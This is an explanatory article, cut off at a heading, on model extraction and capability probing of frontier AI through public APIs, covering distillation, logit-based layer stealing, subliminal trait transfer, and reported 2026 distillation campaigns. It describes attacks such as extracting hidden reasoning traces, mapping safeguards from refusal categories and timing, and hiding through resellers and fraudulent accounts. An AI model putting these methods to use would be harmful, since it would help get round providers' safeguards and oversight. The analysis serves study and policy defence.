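# Model extraction and capability probing of frontier AI systems through public APIs

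## What a public API is and what its users can learn

An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send text to an AI model and receive its answers. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other providers run AI models and sell access to them this way, including their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Most customers use the answers directly, for example to run a help desk or write code. But a rival company can also train its own model on them, which is one form of model extraction. The other form is using the answers to work out facts that the provider keeps secret. Governments and researchers can also use the API to measure what a model can do (capability probing) or to learn what it refuses and how reliably (safeguard probing).

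In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese AI companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Such a campaign consists of sending a model questions and collecting its answers, and no single question needs to look unusual.

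### One query, there and back

Suppose a small software firm wants to use a model for arithmetic. It opens an account with an e-mail address and a credit card and accepts the terms of service, the contract that governs use of the model. It gets a key, a secret string that its software attaches to every request so that the provider knows whom to charge. The software then sends a prompt, the text the model is to respond to. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, uses a prompt that asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462.

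On the provider's servers, software first splits the prompt into tokens, the units in which a language model processes text. A token may be a short word, a piece of a longer one, a few digits or a punctuation mark. The model is a very long calculation, and its weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it runs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the provider. The calculation takes the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ, and gives a probability P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) for every token that could come next. The server picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation until the answer, called the output, is complete.

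The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Engineers prefer to work with logarithms, which they can add instead of multiplying. For example, a token with probability 0.9 has a log probability of about −0.1, and a token with probability 0.01 has a log probability of about −4.6. Users can learn more from these numbers than from the text alone, which shows only the tokens the server picked and not how likely the alternatives were.

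Frontier models now usually write a reasoning trace before the final answer. This is intermediate text in which the model tries approaches and checks results. For the divisor question, the trace in Anthropic's example uses Euclid's algorithm: 1071 is twice 462 with 147 left over, 462 is three times 147 with 21 left over, and 147 is exactly seven times 21, so the answer is 21. How much of the trace the customer can read depends on the provider.

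### What the customer sees

Anthropic's customers never receive the raw reasoning trace in readable form. They can request a summary written by a second model, but most of the company's recent models return no reasoning text by default. The API sends the full trace encrypted, so that the customer's software can return it on the next turn of a conversation. OpenAI also keeps the text of its models' reasoning out of the API's responses, but it reports how many reasoning tokens the model used, from a few hundred to tens of thousands, because it charges for them. According to a reply in *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a 300-token answer that took 3,000 hidden tokens is billed as roughly 3,300 tokens.

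By contrast, the API of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, returns the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, in a field next to the answer, as DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* explains. The company has less to protect by hiding the trace because it also publishes model weights, and anyone who runs them can read the trace directly.

APIs once routinely returned token probabilities, and their technical formats still include fields for them. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), a published specification for model APIs, has a setting for how many of the most likely tokens to return at each position, with their log probabilities, and one of OpenAI's own formats has a similar field. For the strongest models, the field is often unavailable. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, token probabilities are available only with reasoning switched off, which some smaller models in the family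 allow but GPT-6 Astra does not. A developer who posted *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* on a Google forum got no probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. This is one developer's experience, and Google may have had various reasons for the difference.

Customers also learn from refusals. Some safeguards against harmful help are trained into the model, which learns to decline certain requests. Others are classifiers, separate programs that check requests or outputs for signs of misuse. When one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a request, the customer receives a response marked as a refusal, usually with a category. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories, including cyber harm, biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, and attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning.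 An honest developer can learn from the category what to change, and someone mapping the safeguards can learn which rule the request triggered. Anthropic charges for some refusals even when the model has produced no output, and says this is meant to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale.

Users can also learn from timing. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns customers that answers from the GPT-5.6 models may pause for several seconds partway through while classifiers review them. Such a pause is some evidence that a check took place, though a busy server can also cause a delay.

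The provider keeps the model's weights, its training data and any system instructions, which are text that the provider puts before the customer's prompt to steer the model's behaviour. Customers can guess at all of these from the model's answers, and some try to do so systematically.

### What the provider sees, and what an intermediary can hide

The provider of a closed model can see much more about a customer than the customer can see about the model. *Adversarial Distillation*, a June 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides what a provider can observe into four kinds of signal. The provider can lose much of this information when the customer goes through a reseller or a routing service.

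| Signal | What a direct customer reveals | What a reseller or router can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The text of each request and of the answer | Very little, since the model needs the prompt in order to answer |
| Identity | Account, e-mail address, payment card, billing address | The customer's name, behind the intermediary's own credentials |
| Network | Internet address, and whether it fits the account's stated location | Where the request began |
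| Behaviour | Volume, repeated templates, sudden moves to a new model | The overall pattern, once other customers' traffic surrounds it or several providers each receive a part |

Many intermediaries are ordinary businesses. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run other companies' models in their own data centres. If a customer uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon is the provider and receives the request, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of it. Amazon promises customers that it will not share their prompts and outputs with the models' developers. OpenRouter and similar services give developers a single connection to many providers, so they can get the best price or have a backup during an outage. Other intermediaries exist to get around restrictions. CNAS describes a trade in "transfer stations", which resell access to American models to users in China, where the providers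 do not offer it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the US agencies' September 2026 advisory also described how the firms had disguised their requests.

Providers can ask intermediaries to supply some of the lost information. OpenAI asks any business that serves individual users to attach a stable, privacy-preserving identifier for each user. This helps when the intermediary is honest, but an operator whose business is concealment has no reason to comply, or can invent the identifiers.

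A provider may hold every prompt in a campaign and still not know who sent them. Identification means gathering factual evidence about who was behind a set of queries. Attribution, in the legal sense, is the further step of finding that an act counts as the act of a state. Both are harder for outsiders, because most of the record is in the logs of the companies that handled the requests. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a Just Security article describing research by Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel's Law Reform Institute, points out that someone prompting a public model leaves little evidence that others could discover independently.

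### Three aims of systematic querying

People who query a model systematically may want to copy its behaviour. They collect its outputs and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. The original model is called the teacher and the new one the student. The technique is not improper in itself. Developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and OpenAI offers its business customers tools for making custom versions of its models. Distillation is unauthorised when the teacher's provider has forbidden it or tried to block it. Official documents call this adversarial or malicious distillation.

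A second aim is to recover hidden properties, such as the system instructions, the full reasoning trace or technical facts about how the model works. This may serve the first aim, because a recovered trace makes good training material. In a White House memo of April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused mostly China-based actors of pursuing both aims by trying to "expose proprietary information" and to "extract capabilities from American AI models", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

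The third aim is to measure capabilities or safeguards. The Law Reform Institute tested whether public models could produce weapons-related technical information that US export law controls. With the help of an expert in those rules, it questioned models from four leading American developers, and every model produced information that would probably fall under the controls in at least one category of defence article. The institute did not build anything to check that the information was correct, and it asked its questions plainly, without tricks to get past safeguards. Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into drawing out a model's best performance, and a result obtained with little of it gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

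A single prompt can serve all three aims. With the earlier question about 1071 and 462, a company building a mathematics model could store the worked answer as a training example, an evaluator could mark 21 as correct, and someone curious about the hidden reasoning could compare the billed token count with the length of the visible answer. The provider receives the same prompt in each case, so the prompt alone doesn't reveal the aim. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty in its own filters, where harmless machine-learning work can trigger the category for competing AI development and harmless security work can trigger the one for cyber harm.

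The content of a prompt therefore does little to make the distinction, which has to be based on purpose, scale and manner of access. CNAS includes all three in its definition of adversarial distillation, which requires extraction "at scale", through unauthorized access, to develop models for a foreign adversary or for entities under its jurisdiction or direction. The last condition suits a paper on national security, but it excludes an American start-up that did the same thing to an American provider for its own benefit, even though the start-up might have broken the same contract.

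Of the three, scale is the easiest to observe. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of programming ability, has 500 problems, whereas Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. But a business with a popular chatbot can send millions of requests for ordinary reasons, and a tester who repeats every question many times can also generate heavy traffic. Manner of access is stronger evidence when the provider can establish it, because someone who uses a false name usually expects to be refused under their real one. Purpose is the hardest to observe, because the provider has to infer it from the other signals or from what the customer later publishes or sells.

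### How extraction differs from stealing weights

The model's weights stay on the provider's systems when people use the API. To steal them, someone has to break into those systems or get help from an insider. A successful thief would have the model itself, and the provider could no longer cut off access. According to Just Security's article, the thief could then run the model without restrictions, modify it for harmful purposes, or study it to build a competing system.

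A company that distils a model through the API gets less than one that steals the weights. It gets only the model's answers, and it needs its own model and computing power to train on them. The trained model, called the student, may come to resemble the original on the tasks the prompts covered but lag well behind on others. Researchers have in a few cases calculated a small part of a model's weights from API answers alone, but a student made by distillation has its own weights. American companies have spent heavily on cybersecurity and on guarding against disloyal employees, but CNAS observes that distillation gets past these protections because it requires no access to the weights. Closing the API would stop this kind of distillation, but it would also end the provider's API business.

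### Five cases

The law and the available defences depend heavily on who is asking and how they obtained access. Five hypothetical cases cover most of the range:

1. **A competitor querying in its own name.** An AI company opens a paid account under its registered name and trains its own coding model on the answers.
2. **A competitor using false accounts.** A company that the provider does not serve buys access through hundreds of accounts in other people's names and collects answers for training.
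3. **A public evaluation institute testing a foreign model.** A government-funded institute pays for access to a model from another country, runs a set of mathematics and cybersecurity tests, and publishes the scores.
4. **An intelligence service querying through a front company.** A spy agency sets up a small consulting firm, whose staff use an ordinary business account to find out how much the model could help with breaking into computer networks.
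5. **An independent researcher testing safeguards without permission.** A university researcher sends a model requests that its terms of service prohibit, counts how many it refuses, and plans to publish the result.

The institute and the intelligence service might send the same cybersecurity questions. The consulting firm in the fourth case could also pass an ordinary identity check, since it is a real company with a bank account. The provider would have to investigate the firm's clients to find out who it was really working for.

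## Model extraction: copying behaviour and recovering hidden properties

Developers first used distillation to shrink models they already owned, and the original method needs more information than most APIs now return.

### The original method

Training several models on the same data and averaging their predictions is a simple way to improve almost any machine-learning system, but running all of them for every user takes a lot of computation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, showed how to transfer most of what such a group had learned to one small model. They built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators.

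Distillation uses the probabilities that a teacher model gives to wrong answers. An image classifier that correctly recognises a photograph of a BMW still gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". A student model trained on these probabilities gets information about which things look alike, which a human label of "BMW" doesn't include.

During training, the student's weights change step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the target. If pᵢ is the teacher's probability for option i and qᵢ is the student's, the loss is

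L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

and it is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. In a language model, the options are the tokens that could come next.

Suppose that only three words can follow "The coffee is still", and that two students have learned different probabilities for them:

| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| warm | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
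| loud | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Loss if the API returns only the word "hot" | | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Loss if the API returns all three probabilities | | 0.65 | 1.60 |

Student B has "warm" and "loud" the wrong way round. If the API returns only "hot", the loss is −log 0.70 for both students, and training cannot tell them apart. With all three probabilities, B's loss is more than twice A's, and training will correct the mistake. (A's loss is not zero because the teacher itself is uncertain.)

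In principle, text alone is enough, because the loss averaged over many sampled words approaches the loss on the full distribution. But this is slow, because the teacher would produce "loud" only about once in a hundred tries, and a real model may have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

When a teacher is very confident, its small probabilities hardly affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore softened them with a setting called temperature. A model first computes a raw score zᵢ for each option, known as a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

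qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T is normally 1. Raising it to 2 would change the teacher's probabilities in the coffee example to 0.567, 0.365 and 0.068, so that the less likely words count for more. The student trains at the same temperature and goes back to 1 afterwards. Where the correct answers are known, it helps to add a second, smaller loss term that rewards the student for getting them right.

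The researchers tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a small one made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. It still recognised most of the 1,010 threes in the test, and after they adjusted one number that made it answer "3" too rarely, it missed only 14. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits, such as a 2 that slightly resembles a 3.

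### How developers use distillation now

A rival that receives only text trains its student model to predict the teacher model's answers token by token, just as it would train on human-written text.

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers refine it with methods such as supervised fine-tuning, where it imitates good solutions, and reinforcement learning, where it gets a reward for solving hard problems. CNAS describes uses for a teacher model's output in both phases.

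The most direct way to copy a model's behaviour is to collect its answers and train another model on them. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a fine-tuning set usually contains around a million prompts, and that good prompts are now often harder to get than good answers.

Reasoning traces make better training material than answers alone. In the earlier question about the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, a student that sees only the answer, 21, learns almost nothing it can use on other numbers. If it also sees the three divisions that lead to the answer, it can learn the method.

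Experts disagree about whether rivals are obtaining the reasoning traces that American providers hide. Lambert believes that Chinese developers get them by circumventing the API's intended behaviour, because the data would otherwise be very hard to train on, but cites no direct evidence. CNAS also considers the models vulnerable to prompts that trick them into revealing their reasoning. But Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary first published by Lawfare, sees no evidence that distillers are getting full hidden traces. Whether rivals have the traces greatly affects how much they can gain, since the best-documented successes come from teacher models whose traces are public.

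A developer can also clean the student's training data by having the teacher flag duplicates, junk and subtle mistakes in reasoning. This use is hard to detect from the finished model because none of the teacher's text needs to end up in the training data.

Finally, the teacher can grade a student's attempts during reinforcement learning. CNAS notes that it takes a capable grader to check whether a student has correctly translated an entire codebase into another programming language, though not to check whether 1 + 2 = 3. Lambert doubts that this adds much in practice, because grading with AI models is messy and the strongest models are too expensive to use at the scale that reinforcement learning requires.

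Developers also use distillation openly on models they control. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds it throughout the post-training of 2026's frontier models. In the off-policy form, the student learns from text the teacher wrote. In the on-policy form, the student writes the text and the teacher evaluates it, usually by giving its own probability for each token. On-policy distillation is easy for a developer that runs both models and much harder for a rival that receives only the teacher's text.

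### How much ability the student gains

In early 2023 several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models performed nearly as well as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users shared online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before they were trained on ChatGPT's answers, and sometimes did worse.

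The student models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the open model did the same 13% of the time before training and 81% after. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers who lacked expert knowledge or the time to check could easily mistake this style for accuracy.

Copying a narrow skill worked much better. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, a model with 13 billion weights scored 20 before training on the general conversations and 15 afterwards. Trained instead on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of the test, it scored 27, close to ChatGPT's 31. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026), Sunny Cheung's review for the Jamestown Foundation, reports that Chinese military researchers later got a similar result with code. They distilled GPT-3.5 into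 smaller models for summarising code and found no significant difference in the accuracy, completeness or concision of the summaries.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use what it learned in pre-training, and that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation. This was reasonable for the models of 2023, but those models were weak by today's standards, and their training data contained few long chains of reasoning.

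Reasoning models changed the picture. DeepSeek used its R1 model as the teacher for several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an analysis by a research group that tracks AI progress, compares their scores on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA):

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
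| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but little more than a third of it on AIME, so a single benchmark can be very misleading about how much has transferred. Estimated compute savings also vary widely. Epoch AI calculates that achieving the same gains through pre-training would have taken several times as much compute on GPQA, but hundreds of times as much or more on MATH.

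Epoch AI estimates the amount of data at around 4 billion tokens, which is tiny compared with a pre-training set but about 27 times the largest amount that Gudibande and colleagues used. The students also started from better base models and trained on full reasoning traces. Because all three changed at once, the comparison doesn't show which mattered most.

Epoch AI has only indirect evidence of how much distillation helps across a wider range of skills. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though other improvements probably account for part of that. People comparing GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini, which Epoch AI treats as a distilled version, preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI tentatively estimates from these cases that distillation can make a developer's computing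 power go several times further, but probably not ten times, which is roughly the largest American companies' lead in computing power over their Chinese competitors. It also warns that distilled models may do well on popular benchmarks and worse elsewhere, especially on tasks that require recalling many facts.

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect better, though at a much smaller scale. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared distillation with ordinary fine-tuning on Tulu 3, a large public post-training dataset. Distillation was better when there was little data, but its advantage shrank as they added more. Using a stronger teacher restored the advantage. This suggests that a company with plenty of its own good data gains from a rival's model mainly where the rival is well ahead. Lambert makes a similar point about new domains such as research-level physics, where answers from a frontier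 model can give a developer its first training examples.

However, the strongest model is not always the best teacher. Lambert reports that open projects have had great difficulty switching to stronger teachers, and that a smaller model often works better. If so, cutting off a rival's access to the newest model may set the rival back less than would be expected from the model's benchmark scores.

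A student model's capability and its resemblance to its teacher are separate properties. A student can solve the same problems in a different way, or copy the teacher's mistakes along with its tone. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six text-only extraction methods on both capability and fidelity, meaning how closely the student's behaviour matches the teacher's. The teacher was a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the student was one with 8 billion, and each method used the same number of queries. Different methods did best on different measures. Many earlier papers used different models, data and numbers of queries, so their claims about which method is better are hard to compare.

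### Why outsiders cannot measure distillation's share

To measure how much of a large model's capability comes from distillation, someone would have to train it twice, once with the teacher's outputs and once without, and keep everything else the same. CNAS points out that outside analysts have neither the developer's base model nor its training data. They also lack the distilled data, which is spread across the companies that host American models. Even if they had all of this, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer could run the comparison on a small model, but it has little reason to publish the result.

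Benchmark scores don't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles such as those in the ARC-AGI test. CNAS considers this consistent with distillation, because technical skills may be easier to extract, but the same pattern could appear if developers spent their limited resources on the skills customers pay for. Epoch AI has found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026, but this doesn't show how the developers kept the gap that small.

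Some models give the wrong answer when asked who they are or who made them. Cheung describes experiments in which a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences found that Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. Lambert sees such answers as a natural result of training on another model's text. But they are poor evidence of how much a developer copied from another model, because a model can also learn them from chatbot conversations that people post online. Gudibande and colleagues collected most of their training set from such posts, without using OpenAI's API.

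There is little direct evidence of how much distillation helps, and experts have drawn opposite conclusions. CNAS argues that capable companies in a very competitive market would not put so much effort into distillation unless it helped them. Their effort is good evidence that they expect to benefit, but even a modest benefit could justify the cost, since a few billion tokens are cheap compared with training a frontier model. Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important as developers get more of their models' performance from reinforcement learning. Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek makes some of China's most powerful models, even though it had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude of the three companies that Anthropic accused.

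### Whether safeguards and other traits carry over

A student model trained on a teacher's refusals learns to refuse. In the 2023 experiments, the students' output became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because they learned to decline questionable requests much as ChatGPT did.

But a distiller chooses its own prompts. A company that asks only about mathematics and code will collect few refusals and can delete those before training. The student model also can't inherit the classifiers that some providers run alongside their models. Any safeguards in the finished model may therefore depend mostly on what its own developer adds.

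Cheung warns that distilled Chinese models may lack the original models' protections, but cites no test showing this. Sokhansanj, writing in July 2026, considers the question unresolved and suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, should study whether distillation transfers safeguards or removes them. Researchers would need some information about how the distilled model was trained, because if it helps with a dangerous request, the original model's refusals may have failed to transfer, or the developer may have removed them on purpose.

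Traits can also pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained only on the numbers came to prefer owls too. According to the 2026 Nature version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, broadly harmful behaviour can spread in the same way. Reading through the training data and removing everything objectionable might therefore not keep such traits out of the student.

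Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and the student shared the same base model. A developer that uses one version of its own model to train another would often meet this condition, but a Chinese developer would not meet it by training its own base model on the answers of a competitor's model such as Claude.

Later work has found the effect to be real but fragile. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the general result in a Qwen model, with some differences in the size of the effect. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, linked it to a cheap form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA leaves a model's original weights W₀ alone and learns a small correction to them:

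W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are small matrices of learned numbers, α sets the strength of the correction, and the rank r limits how many independent directions it can take. Nief and colleagues found that the hidden preference passed most strongly at intermediate ranks, and not at all when they trained all the model's weights.

The effect also depended on the text around the question. In one experiment, a model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when given the same system instructions as in training, but in 12.9% when the researchers removed those instructions. These results come from small open models. The original researchers also found the effect in GPT-4.1 models that they fine-tuned through OpenAI's API. OpenAI has not published how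 that service trains models, so the same explanation may not apply there.

A teacher model can pass on abilities this way as well as preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that had learned to count letters in lists of words and then answered unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. The student already had some of this ability, so the training may only have strengthened an existing skill. If this also happens with larger models, a provider that withholds its model's answers on one subject could still pass on some ability in it through answers on other subjects.

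### Recovering hidden properties

Researchers have also used models' answers to calculate facts about the models themselves, sometimes exactly.

They began with much simpler models. In the mid-2010s, Amazon, BigML and others let customers train small prediction models on their own data, and some let them charge other people for using the results. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that an outsider could reconstruct such models from their predictions. One common type, logistic regression, turns a list of inputs x into a probability using the formula

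p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

where w and β are the numbers that the model has learned. A model with d inputs has d + 1 such numbers. The services returned precise probabilities, so each answer gave one equation, and d + 1 answers were usually enough to solve for all the unknowns.

The researchers built their own models on Amazon and BigML to stand in for a victim's. They copied two models on Amazon with 650 and 1,485 queries, and two decision trees on BigML with 1,150 and 4,013. Each copy agreed with the original on every input they tested, and the fastest took 70 seconds. When they used only the predicted category, as they would have to if a service hid its probabilities, they needed up to 100 times as many queries but could still make near-perfect copies of many models.

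A large language model has billions of weights and a far more complicated structure, and nobody has reconstructed a whole one this way. But in March 2024 two groups independently showed that a model's outputs can reveal information about its final layer. Before choosing each token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers. The final layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The number h, called the model's width, is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens.

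As a result, the scores cannot vary freely. For example, if a model has a width of 1 and only three tokens, and its final layer multiplies its single internal number a by 2, 1 and −1, its scores will always be (2a, a, −a). These scores all lie on one straight line in three-dimensional space, so anyone who saw enough of them could work out that the width is 1. Similarly, a real model's scores lie in a space with only h dimensions, however large its vocabulary is, so counting the dimensions reveals the width.

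Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this principle on commercial models with OpenAI's permission. For under $20, they found the widths of two older models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), and recovered each model's entire final layer, W, multiplied by an unknown matrix. They could not determine that matrix because many combinations of internal numbers and final layers produce exactly the same output. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the team not to publish them. The researchers estimated that extracting the full final layers of these two models would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not attempt it.

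Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096, for under $1,000 (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024). Their raw measurement was between 4,600 and 4,650. They thought errors in the data had inflated it, and chose 4,096 because developers traditionally use powers of two. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion weights, so they guessed that GPT-3.5 Turbo used about 7 billion for each token. Its total could be much higher if it was a "mixture of experts", a design in which the model uses only some of its weights for each token.

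Both groups relied on logit bias, a setting that let customers raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. The cheaper methods also used the probabilities that the API returned. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their findings, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. Providers have since generally returned fewer probabilities. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) reports that the APIs for GPT-5 and Claude return none and that Gemini's returns them for the 20 most likely tokens, though the newest Gemini models may return none.

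The final layer has limited practical value because it is a small part of the model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to the layers beneath it. They left open whether such attacks threaten developers more than distillation already does. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) extends the theory by one layer and shows that, in some designs, the same kind of data can reveal a narrow point lower in the network.

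Even a short list of probabilities can reveal information beyond the answer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the scores of the top 20 tokens predicted, better than chance, many details of an input that the question had not asked about.

Finlayson and colleagues thought that customers should keep some access to this information. A model's scores occupy a particular part of the space of possible scores, which works as a signature. If the signature changes, the provider has probably retrained the model. If only the answers change, the provider may have changed the hidden instructions or only some of the weights. An auditor could also use the signature to catch a company selling someone else's open model as its own, unless the company had altered the model slightly to avoid detection.

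Language models also sometimes leak their training data by reproducing passages from it, including e-mails and computer code. Liu, Evans and Xiong propose measuring this risk by the number of queries needed to extract the text. They call a model (l, b)-inextractable if anyone with only API access would need at least 2ᵇ queries on average to make it produce any protected sequence of l tokens. With b = 20, for example, that is about a million queries. They also show that a model can pass a common privacy test, which checks whether an outsider can tell that a particular text was in the training data, and still reproduce that text. This can happen, for instance, when a passage is so famous that the model would be likely to produce it anyway.

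## The distillation campaigns reported between 2024 and 2026

Most publicly reported campaigns of unauthorised distillation involve Chinese developers and American models. The reports come mainly from the American companies that received the queries and the US government. The first reports were of suspicions about DeepSeek's R1 model.

### DeepSeek and R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Its results in mathematics and programming were close to those of o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had launched a few months earlier. OpenAI kept o1's reasoning traces hidden. Nathan Lambert recalls in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of bypassing the API's protections to obtain the traces. OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after R1's release, according to a Bloomberg article in the Taipei Times (2026).

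Little evidence reached the public. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. He cited DeepSeek's paper, which describes using external data, but such data can come from many places besides OpenAI's API. In the review documents for the R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025, DeepSeek had denied training the model on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its pre-training data, which came from the web, would have included some text written by other companies' models.

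### Three disclosures in February 2026

A year later, three American companies described what they had seen on their own systems. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work and of using new methods to get past OpenAI's defences. OpenAI had linked some accounts to DeepSeek employees, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). It made a weaker claim about other Chinese developers and university laboratories, saying they were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for distillation. That leaves open what they did with the answers.

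Google published its own account the same day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that apparently aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the hidden traces. It blames companies and researchers around the world for such attempts but names none. It also saw no direct attacks on its frontier models in 2025 from the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) points out that this was a self-assessment in which Google appears as "the victim and the hero".

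The most detailed disclosure was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. Anthropic accused three companies of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the companies got access through resellers that ran many fraudulent accounts.

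Moonshot and MiniMax mostly targeted Claude's programming and tool-use skills, according to Anthropic. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, and those grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Others asked for harmless versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from subjects that China censors.

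Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three identifications, which it based on IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same users. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. It also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

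A link to named researchers is stronger evidence than timing, because many ordinary customers also switch quickly to a new model. Anthropic published none of the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check either kind of evidence.

### How much text the exchanges contained

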